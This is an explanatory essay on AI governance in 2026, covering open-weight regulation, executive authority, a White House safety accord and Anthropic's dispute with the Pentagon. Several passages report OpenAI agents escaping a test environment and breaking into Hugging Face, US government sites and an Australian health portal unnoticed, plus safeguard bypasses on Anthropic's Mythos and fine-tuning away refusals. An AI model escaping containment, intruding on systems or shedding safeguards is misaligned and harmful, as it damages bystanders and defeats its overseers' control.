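Amodei conceded in his July post for Anthropic that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree. He thinks agreement may be possible on biological weapons, because a pandemic would threaten China too. The two governments have taken a small step by planning a hotline to report AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Z.ai's part in writing a testing procedure is also encouraging, but the procedure is voluntary.

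Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most capable open models are Chinese, so an American rule that didn't cover them would miss many of the models it is meant for. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, would put Chinese models through the same mandatory tests as any others. The United States could enforce this on companies that sell or host the models in America, but it could not stop a developer in China from publishing a model that had failed. Chinese developers who want American customers would still have a reason to cooperate.

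### Whether a ban could work

A government could probably stop its own companies from publishing frontier weights. Few companies can train such models, and all of them have offices, bank accounts and staff. The government could also order hosting sites and cloud companies to drop particular models. But it would be very unlikely to stop people from copying a file that is already public.

Running a model as large as Kimi K3 is harder than copying it, because running it takes a cluster of specialised processors. If American cloud companies had to drop the model, most of its lawful users in America would lose it, while a criminal group could rent machines in another country. Such a ban would mostly affect people who meant no harm, as Amodei argued when he opposed one. It would also get harder to enforce as smaller models improved, because people can run those at home without anyone noticing.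 In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about trade restrictions, which he thinks can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

An American ban might also be unconstitutional. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to publish encryption software abroad. A panel of federal appeals judges ruled in 1999 that this violated the right to free speech, because programmers use source code to communicate ideas. The court later withdrew the ruling to reconsider the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court decided it. Model weights have a weaker claim to protection, because nobody can read them as a programmer reads code. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech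 protections into any licensing system regardless. Compulsory testing raises the same constitutional doubt if a developer needs the government's permission to publish.

### Open models under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act already sets binding rules, which are more lenient for open models in some respects. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model's weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it can skip some of the technical documentation that other developers must prepare. It still needs a copyright policy and must publish a summary of its training data. Kimi K3's licence would probably not qualify because it sets conditions for large businesses.

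The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model that took more than $10^{25}$ calculations to train. The imagined model would exceed this threshold, so its developer, whatever its size, would have to evaluate the model, test it against deliberate attacks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties. Özcan and colleagues note that, because open models are hard to monitor after release, the code encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards beforehand and on warning the people who will build on the model.

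Under the Act, developers run the tests, notify the European Commission and decide for themselves whether to release a model. They do not need anyone's approval, so Europe has compulsory testing but not the power to block a release in advance, which Amodei wants.

Someone who modifies a model can take on the developer's legal duties only if the change is substantial. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of about a third of the computing power used for the original training. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so people who make an open model more dangerous will usually fall below the threshold.

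Under the Act's timetable, the Commission can enforce these rules from August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order the developer to withdraw or recall a model. Such an order could stop the developer of an open model from offering further downloads, but it would not delete the copies people already have.

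## Whether technology executives should decide how AI is used

In the United States, regulators still usually cannot stop a release, so the developer's executives decide whether to go ahead. But "deciding how AI is used" covers at least four kinds of decision, and executives have much more control over some than others.

| Decision | Example | Who can overrule the executives |
|---|---|---|
| What to build | OpenAI trained the prototype that helped break into Hugging Face | Hardly anyone in advance |
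| Whom to give it to | Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to partners it had picked | The US government, which made Anthropic cut off foreign users of later models in June 2026 |
| What uses to forbid | Anthropic's models refused much of Hugging Face's investigation | Customers, by switching to another model, and sometimes courts |
| What rules society adopts | Anthropic gave $20 million to a political group that favours AI regulation | Legislators and voters, whom executives can only try to influence |

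A company that publishes its weights makes the first two decisions for everybody and largely gives up the third.

### The argument against executives

The argument that executives should not have the final say has four premises:

1. Their decisions bind people who never agreed to them.
2. Executives are not accountable to those people.
3. Executives profit from the outcome.
4. Technical skill gives nobody authority over other people's values.

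*Legitimacy* is the right to make decisions that bind others. *Accountability* means being answerable to others who can sanction, overrule or remove the decision-maker. Both differ from competence, the ability to decide well. A surgeon may know better than anyone that an operation would help, but has no right to operate on an adult who refuses. A parliament can have the right to pass an AI law even if its members know very little about AI.

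"Bind" is too strong a word for much of what AI companies do, because somebody who dislikes Claude can use another assistant or none. The first premise holds best for systems that an employer or a government makes people use, and for harm to bystanders such as Hugging Face, which never agreed to take part in OpenAI's hacking test and could not opt out of it.

Executives do answer to boards and shareholders, which is consistent with the second premise. Those groups mostly want the company to do well, and they bear only a small part of the risk it creates.

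Profit alone would not disqualify anyone from deciding how AI is used, since drug companies also profit from their products. Profit matters more when nobody independent checks the decision. Amodei said on a podcast in February 2026 that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). Mrinank Sharma, an Anthropic safety researcher, resigned that month and wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions".

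Truthdig's opinion piece *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* makes the argument more angrily, calling the companies' conduct a form of tyranny. It compares them to a fertiliser maker whose chief executive announces that a new compound might explode and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would not let the executive decide whether the risk was worth taking. The comparison is fair on that point, but it leaves out the benefits that AI's developers expect. The odds of an AI catastrophe are also guesses, while a chemist's estimate of the risk of an explosion need not be.

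### Executives on their own authority

Amodei has accepted much of this argument in public. In a *60 Minutes* interview broadcast in November 2025, he said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that so few companies and people were making these decisions. When Anderson Cooper asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one." Critics suspect that his calls for regulation serve Anthropic, but his answer is true whatever his motives. That alone does little to settle whether executives should make these decisions, because the heads of car companies and newspapers aren't elected either.

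In 2016 Altman told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI planned to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board. He said that if he weren't involved, he would wonder why these people got to decide what happened to him. OpenAI never held such an election. Truthdig calls the promise a lie, but Altman had described a plan, and people abandon plans for many reasons. The failure shows that a company can drop such a commitment without outsiders being able to object.

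Yann LeCun told Axios in the spring of 2026, "Don't listen to CEOs," because they have "a vested interest" in making their products seem powerful. His advice was about whom to believe on AI's effect on jobs, not who should decide how AI is used. Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026) places the remark in the context of Amodei's forecast that AI could soon affect half of entry-level jobs in fields such as law and finance. LeCun had already written that nobody should listen to Amodei, Altman, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton "or me on this topic", and had recommended listening to economists who study labour markets.

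This argument is about competence and motive, so it would apply even if voters had elected all of these people. It also gives economists no authority. They may be able to estimate how many jobs a technology will destroy, but they can't determine whether a society should accept the loss in return for cheaper legal advice. LeCun also runs a company, AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion to develop an alternative to language models, so by his own rule people should be careful about what he says about competitors' products.

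### The case for letting executives decide

Ownership gives executives a good claim to some of these decisions. An AI company may refuse to let its model write malware, just as a printer may refuse to print a poster. The customer is no worse off and can ask someone else. The claim gets weaker when only a few companies sell the best models and people have come to depend on them. It also covers only the company's own product, just as owning a car doesn't give the driver a right to endanger pedestrians. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has raised the harder question of whether a company may forbid uses that its own government wants.

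Executives also point out that customers and courts already constrain them. OpenAI faces a class action under California law over the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic warned prospective shareholders of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A company that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to be careful. But customers mainly punish failures that affect them. Courts act after the harm, when they can identify a victim and a cause. A company that contributed to a pandemic could not pay for the damage. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wants stronger legal liability, partly because, he argues, the American people now bear the costs of developers' unsafe decisions.

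Another argument for letting executives decide is that their companies know the models best, but the companies don't always know what their own models are doing. President Trump said in September 2026 that the models' complexity makes it very hard for outsiders to examine them. Any sensible regulator would need the developers' help, because they have the training records, the unreleased versions and the people who built the models. But OpenAI confirmed that month that its agents had got into websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission in the middle of the year. According to Görgen (2026) in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, the company had not noticed the intrusions, and outside researchers at the laboratory Transluce found them. Months before the Hugging Face attack, employees had reportedly warned OpenAI's management that it was not monitoring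 new models properly during tests, and were told that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule.

The best argument for letting executives decide how AI is used is that somebody has to while there is no law. A company that declines to set limits on its model is still deciding to sell it without limits. Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force.

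This justifies provisional authority, which executives should give up once a law exists, and it is less convincing from anyone who tries to delay the law. In February 2026 Amodei said he liked the idea of representative governments helping to write Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the values Anthropic wants its model to have, but "wouldn't do this today because the legislative process is so slow". Legislatures are slow compared with AI development, but the companies largely set the pace of that development. If slow legislation is reason enough for companies to decide, their provisional authority may never end.

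When a CBS interviewer asked Amodei in September if he would hand the technology over to the government, he answered that a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could. He preferred "some kind of joint governance" by several elected governments, which he said would take years to arrange.

### The White House commitment

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the six leaders as Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Each company agreed to put internal controls on its models, assign staff to prevent unintended break-ins, hire an external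 auditor, and set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Neither he nor the companies announced a way to enforce it. Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that break it but did not name any.

If an auditor finds that one of these companies cannot tell when its agents leave a test environment, the auditor reports this to a committee of the company's own directors. Görgen points out that no public authority receives the report or can impose a penalty. The directors may order the executives to fix the problem, which would be a real improvement on having no audit, but people outside the company may never learn about it. At Meta, even the directors' power is limited, because Zuckerberg's special shares have long given him a majority of the votes that elect them.

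*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that the companies would be "policing each other". Competitors have a motive to expose one another's failures, but none of the accord's four steps gives Google a right to see OpenAI's audit.

Trump's signature gives the accord some legitimacy, since voters elected him, and Zuckerberg told reporters that it was only a start. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps" into law over time. Companies made similar promises in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Those commitments were supposed to last until regulations on the same issues came into force, but more than three years later Congress has not passed any. At the AI Seoul Summit (2024), companies agreed that they were "accountable" for developing frontier AI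 safely. They promised to meet this obligation by assigning roles and reviewing their own internal frameworks, which is good management but gives nobody outside the companies the power to overrule them.

The accord at first had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed to some with the administration's AI task force, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards, and it will "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Public deadlines make it easier for journalists and investors to notice a company that has done nothing, so the accord is now somewhat stronger than it was in September.

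The companies are also trying to shape the rules that will apply to them. In July, according to Görgen, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind began talks about a private standards body that would define, among other things, how developers report incidents. Altman told his employees that the laboratories would have to do this without the government. Companies in many industries write technical standards, often well, but they are a poor choice to write the rules on incident reporting because they may have incidents of their own to report. OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the portal of Australia's public health system, and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox.

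### Altman's "bad things"

A week after the White House meeting, the press reported an answer Altman had given on a Politico podcast. Asked how OpenAI's view of new AI rules differed from Anthropic's, he said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for the technology's benefits and "people having the agency". The headline of Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'* (2026) illustrates the reaction.

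The rest of Altman's answer, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*, is more moderate. Altman said he would not accept severe restrictions on access even if they prevented every major hack and scam, because people will do far more good than bad with AI. He excluded catastrophic risks and wanted society to accept only risks that are "bounded" and that "we understand".

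This is hard to dispute as a general view about technology, since every country that allows cars accepts deaths on the road. Altman also has a good point about consent. A company or government that shuts people out of a useful technology to protect them is also making a decision for them without their agreement. The first premise of the argument against executives therefore counts against excessive caution as well as recklessness.

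With cars, though, legislatures set the speed limits, license the drivers and make them buy insurance. Pedestrians have had some small say in how much danger is acceptable, and can usually claim compensation. In his answer, Altman does not specify who would set the corresponding limits for AI. At present his own company sets many of them each time it decides that a model is ready. The Hugging Face attack also does not fit well in his category of risks that "we understand", because OpenAI's models escaped the test environment in a way the company had not foreseen.

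Executives such as Altman have as much right as anyone to argue that a risk is worth taking. The objection applies only when the company acts on that argument and other people bear the risk. Altman also accepts some rules. In August OpenAI backed California's SB 53 and asked the state to require monitoring during development as well. Amodei's proposed regulator would go further, since it could block a release that Altman or Amodei considered acceptable.

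### Whether to hand decisions to AI

In November the debate turned to whether people should keep making these decisions at all. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, citing unnamed sources, that executives at rival companies were resisting "a common view inside Anthropic" that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. An old Anthropic slide made public in a lawsuit also described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

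Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should be subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security, according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Axios stood by its report. The two accounts don't strictly conflict, because Amodei spoke for himself and Mills described a view among his colleagues.

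Amodei's rivals took much the same position. Altman had called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea" earlier that month, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) names Alexandr Wang of Meta as another critic of a "handover". Amodei accused unnamed competitors of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they used phrases like "human control" while building the same kind of products as Anthropic. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). They all sell AI that does work people used to do, and they all have reasons to reassure the public. Anthropic's shares had started trading on 19 November, less than a week before the dispute.

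Amodei thought the report had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction is useful, but many tasks involve both. An AI system that reads a disability claim, checks the medical records and rejects the application has completed a task and also exercised state power over someone. If officials approve its recommendations without reading them, it can exercise that power without anyone formally handing it over. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears a similar loss of control, in which people still hold their offices but no longer understand the financial and political systems they are supposed to run.

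AI development is another such task. Anthropic has said that Claude already wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September. Amodei accepts that if AI systems build their successors with too little supervision, AI capabilities could grow too fast for people to control or adapt to. He wants meaningful human supervision to continue.

The journalist Garrison Lovely, who has written a book critical of the industry, thought Amodei's appeal to democracy came too late. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026), he argued that a legitimate democratic process would begin with whether to build such a technology "in the first place". Amodei describes AI as a general substitute for human labour, and Lovely asked whether the public of any country would vote for that. About 1,000 Americans helped revise Claude's constitution, but Lovely considered this little more than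 market research because the company decides whether to ask and what to do with the answers.

Lovely is right that Amodei tends to speak of democratic control over how people *use* AI, while companies still decide whether to build it. But societies have rarely voted on inventions beforehand. There was no referendum on the internet, and requiring prior consent for every important technology would have stopped many that people now value. Lovely replies by imagining an entrepreneur who develops nuclear weapons first and is merely open to the idea that governments should have a say in their use. That comparison would be unfair to most inventors, but it is harder for Amodei to reject because he has written that a country's security advisers might reasonably consider powerful AI the most serious threat in a century.

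Building AI limits later democratic choices without eliminating them. A legislature can still forbid a use, block a release or halt further training, but it cannot recall published weights or make researchers forget a method. Every month, more businesses depend on the models and more investors have money in them.

If Congress adopts it, Amodei's proposal to let the government block the training of frontier models would meet much of the objection for future ones. Meanwhile, Anthropic continues to build frontier models. Each developer can argue that stopping alone would achieve little because its competitors would carry on. This may well be true, but it doesn't give any of them the public's consent.

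### Boards, trusts and charters

Some AI companies have tried to make themselves accountable from within. OpenAI's 2018 charter declares a primary duty to humanity, but the public has no seat on the board and cannot sue. The directors may be good ones, but they were chosen within the company, not elected as Altman had proposed. According to Truthdig, they included Altman, the heads of Quora and the Gates Foundation, a former Sony president, a retired American general and a computer scientist.

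In November 2023 OpenAI's directors, who legally answered to a charity's mission and not to investors, dismissed Altman for not being candid with them. Nearly all of the employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The directors explained their decision badly and may have been wrong, but the episode suggests that a board's formal power to dismiss an executive has little effect if the staff and investors will not accept its decision.

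In 2023 Anthropic described a different arrangement, a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors, eventually a majority. The trust addresses the concern about profit better than an ordinary board does. It does less to make the company accountable to the public, because the trustees choose their own successors and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

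OpenAI and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations, whose directors are legally required to weigh a stated public purpose against profit. In Delaware, where many American companies register, only shareholders with a sufficient stake can sue to enforce that duty, so someone who loses a job or is hacked cannot sue over how the directors struck the balance.

Public officials have had some success where a charter gave them something to enforce. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have gone to court to stop it, because the company had started as a charity and they supervise charities. They used that power to obtain conditions, including one that directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety. Voters can remove both attorneys general, so this was accountability to the public. But it depended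 on OpenAI having started as a charity, and no official has the same power over Google or Meta.

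## When a government and a company disagree over use

In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, was angry with Anthropic because it had refused to let the military use its Claude models for two purposes. He wrote that the president and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Much of the argument against letting executives decide how AI is used is that they are unelected, and Hegseth had the power to act on that objection. The dispute is the clearest test so far of the idea that elected governments should decide instead.

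### The refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

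Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would label the company a supply-chain risk or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is standing up to the US Department of War* reported that Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, called him a liar with a "God-complex" and wrote that the department would obey the law "but not bend to whims of any one for-profit tech company".

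On the afternoon of 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred companies that work for the military from doing any business with Anthropic. He made the designation formal on 3 March under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about whether the government could punish a company for refusing to allow a particular use of its model. Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude. Amodei had called the choice of contractors the department's prerogative and offered to help it move to another supplier.

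### Rival laboratories

More than 300 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their leaders to "stand together" and refuse the same demands. Some later filed, in their personal capacities, a court brief supporting Anthropic.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. Sam Altman said the agreement upheld bans on domestic mass surveillance and on using force without human responsibility. He also said the Pentagon should offer every AI company the same terms. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's protections were "safety theater", according to a leaked memo the government cited in court.

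By Altman's account, the Pentagon had accepted roughly the same limits from OpenAI that it was punishing Anthropic for requesting. But Hegseth had ordered in January that every AI contract must allow "any lawful use", so OpenAI's limits probably restated existing law. Anthropic wanted to restrict some lawful uses as well.

### The government's argument

The Pentagon's case has four premises:

1. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces and appoints the people who run them.
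2. Those officials should decide how the military operates, within the law.
3. A supplier that forbids some lawful uses takes part of that decision away from them.
4. A supplier that objects to a mission might make its product fail during it.

It concludes that the military should rely only on suppliers that accept every lawful use.

Amodei did not contest the first two. He wrote in his refusal that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". The third depends on whether the customer can go elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. If so, Anthropic had no veto. But changing suppliers takes time, and the Pentagon allowed itself up to 180 days to remove Claude.

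Michael also said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. If so, that was a bad idea, because soldiers cannot wait for a supplier's permission. Yet Anthropic offered the exceptions to make its limits less rigid, and the Pentagon took the offer as a demand for a place in the chain of command.

The fourth premise fared worst in court. Michael had warned in a 2 March memo that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic showed, and no one disputed, that it cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has it. It also cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude to do, so it could not enforce its two limits, which existed only in the contract.

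Michael also cited as evidence an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about Claude's role in an operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

A narrower worry is that Anthropic could train its own moral views into the next version of Claude. Any developer could do that, including one that had signed the Pentagon's contract, and the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other models of its kind. Its remaining argument was that it no longer trusted Anthropic. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made the government's case better than Michael did, arguing that a military that depends on a system faces real uncertainty if the vendor reserves control over lawful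 uses of it. This is a good reason to choose another vendor, but it doesn't explain why an army uniform supplier should have to stop using Claude for its accounting.

### The company's argument

Anthropic's case also has four premises, though Amodei left the second implicit:

1. A seller may refuse to supply a use that it considers wrong or unsafe.
2. Executive officials are only one part of a democracy.
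3. A use may be lawful only because legislators have not yet dealt with it.
4. The developer knows what its model cannot do reliably.

It concludes that Anthropic could keep its two limits and that officials should not punish it for doing so.

The third premise is why a promise to obey the law did not satisfy the company. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) pointed out that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. DW reported that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and noted that it was illegal. Both statements can be true if Parnell did not count the analysis of purchased records as surveillance. Fortune (2026)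 suggested that the dispute might rest on such definitions. An Anthropic spokesperson told the magazine that the Pentagon's last offer contained "legalese" that would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards at will.

However, if Congress has not decided a question, a company's contract settles it no more democratically than a secretary's memo does. Anthropic's better defence is that its refusal left the question open. The Pentagon could buy from someone else, and Congress could still permit or forbid the practice. A secret surveillance programme would be harder for voters to reconsider, because they might never hear of it.

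Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was instead technical. He conceded that they might be critical to national defence, but thought that today's models were too unreliable to control them. This claim could stop being true as models improve. The Pentagon was also able to contest it, since it tests each new Claude model before using it. Amodei offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable, but by his account it did not accept.

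A company's right to refuse has limits. Congress passed the Defense Production Act because a country at war may need goods that their makers would rather not supply. Hegseth threatened both to use the Act and to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", since one implied that Claude was essential and the other that it was a danger. They are not strictly contradictory, because a government may depend on a supplier it distrusts, and a supply-chain risk matters most when it does. But such a government would normally hurry to replace the supplier. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael instead sent Amodei new contract wording with the message "I think we are very close here".

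### Two rulings

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it a hearing beforehand. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance and praised its work. Nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. In his memo, Michael then cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown.

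Lin also found that the law at issue did not apply to Anthropic. Congress passed it in 2010 to protect military systems from sabotage by an "adversary." She left the Pentagon free to choose any AI supplier.

The other case, under a 2018 law, went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which in April refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court, which weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage military procurement during a war. Former judges, retired military leaders, civil-liberties groups and technology trade associations filed briefs for Anthropic, while the docket lists one for the government, from Thayer.

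On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, in an opinion described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that it applies even without a bad motive. They accepted that Anthropic had no way to switch Claude off, but noted that the company shapes each new version through training and that the military cannot keep using old versions forever.

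Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate" meant deceptive acts, like the sabotage listed beside it in the law, and that Congress had not aimed the law at a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The laws define the risk differently, so the two courts could reach opposite results without contradicting each other on that point. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The courts did disagree about free speech. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces Katsas's reasoning that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, that the Pentagon had kept buying from it, and that this changed only when Anthropic refused a contract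 term.

The timing does not show whether the government was reacting to Anthropic's refusal or to its public criticism, because Amodei's statement of 26 February contained both. Hegseth had tied his threat to the contract two days earlier, which supports Katsas's view. The breadth of the punishment supports Lin's, because a customer worried about one product in its own systems does not need to forbid its suppliers from buying anything from the maker. The refusal probably triggered the government's action, and the public criticism probably made it harsher.

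On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. He noted that the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law stands until the court acts.

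### The order on foreign nationals

On 12 June 2026, while both cases were pending, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied to foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying, presumably because it had no reliable way to tell which customers were foreign. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised other developers to consider whether they needed to check their users' nationality.

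The government feared that people could bypass the models' safeguards. According to 9to5Mac, an official told Axios that the department had acted after another company claimed to have done so with Mythos. By the same account, the administration had tried and failed to stop Anthropic from releasing the model.

Officials allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again in late June and lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 came back the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). But Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026)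 reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed.

The order's effect abroad lasted longer than the order itself. Days after the order took effect, Yann LeCun said at the VivaTech fair in Paris that he had spoken with several governments and that all of them wanted AI sovereignty, Maddyness reported. Their citizens had lost access to two products and then regained it, without a vote in the decision or a part in the talks that restored access.

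### State authority and democratic legitimacy

*State authority* is officials' legal power to issue and enforce orders. *Democratic legitimacy* is a right to bind people that comes from those people, through elections, open lawmaking and courts that can overrule officials. Officials can have plenty of state authority with little democratic legitimacy. Hegseth treated the two as the same thing when he wrote that the president and the people would decide.

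| Decision | Basis in law | What happened when others challenged it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's two limits | A contract that the Pentagon could end | The Pentagon ended it |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic | None, Lin found | Lin set it aside |
| The designation under the 2018 law | A supply-chain law, which two of three judges read broadly | The appeals court upheld it |
| The June order | Export controls | Officials lifted it after private talks with Anthropic |

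An election gives a president a general mandate, which no company executive has, but it does not show that voters approve of every order that follows. Congress had not voted on whether the military should use AI to analyse purchased records about Americans, and when it passed the supply-chain law in 2018, nobody was selling language models to the Pentagon. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words indicated other threats. If he is right, Hegseth also lacked legal authority. If he is wrong, Hegseth acted lawfully, but the judges decided only that he had stayed within his powers, not whether the public wanted him to use them this way.

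Trump's post of 27 February shows the difference more crudely. He threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful while agencies stopped using Claude. He named no law that the company would be breaking, and being elected does not entitle a president to invent offences.

The June order had a more familiar purpose. Governments have long restricted the export of dangerous technology, and they may need to act quickly if a model's safeguards fail. The order's weakness was that the public could not tell whether it was justified, because the government did not publish its evidence of the danger and the content of the agreement that ended the order remained unclear.

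Amodei admits that Anthropic has no democratic legitimacy, but a company needs little to decline a sale, unless it is the military's only possible supplier and its refusal amounts to a national policy. So the objection that executives are unelected does not by itself justify Hegseth's response. It supports giving the decision to institutions that answer to the public, rather than to one secretary with a three-day deadline.

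### If the weights had been public

If Claude had been an open-weight model, the Pentagon would not have needed Amodei's consent. It could have downloaded the weights, fine-tuned the model to remove any refusals, and used it for whatever it considered lawful. Anthropic might have written its two limits into a licence, but it would have had no contract to withhold and probably no way to learn of a breach.

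Open weights would have changed less in practice than it might seem, because Anthropic already could not watch or stop the military's use of Claude. But the contract let Anthropic object, and its objection made the public aware of the question. With open weights, the Pentagon could have started analysing purchased records without asking anyone outside the government. Only the law would have protected Americans, and Amodei complained that the law had not caught up.

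If Anthropic's model had been open for anyone to download, Hegseth could have used it as he wished, but so could foreign armies, and neither he nor Anthropic could have set terms for them. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, which would have been pointless if they could download the model. The Pentagon would also still have had part of its original worry, because it would have faced the same risk of hidden flaws as a country that runs its public services on a Chinese model.

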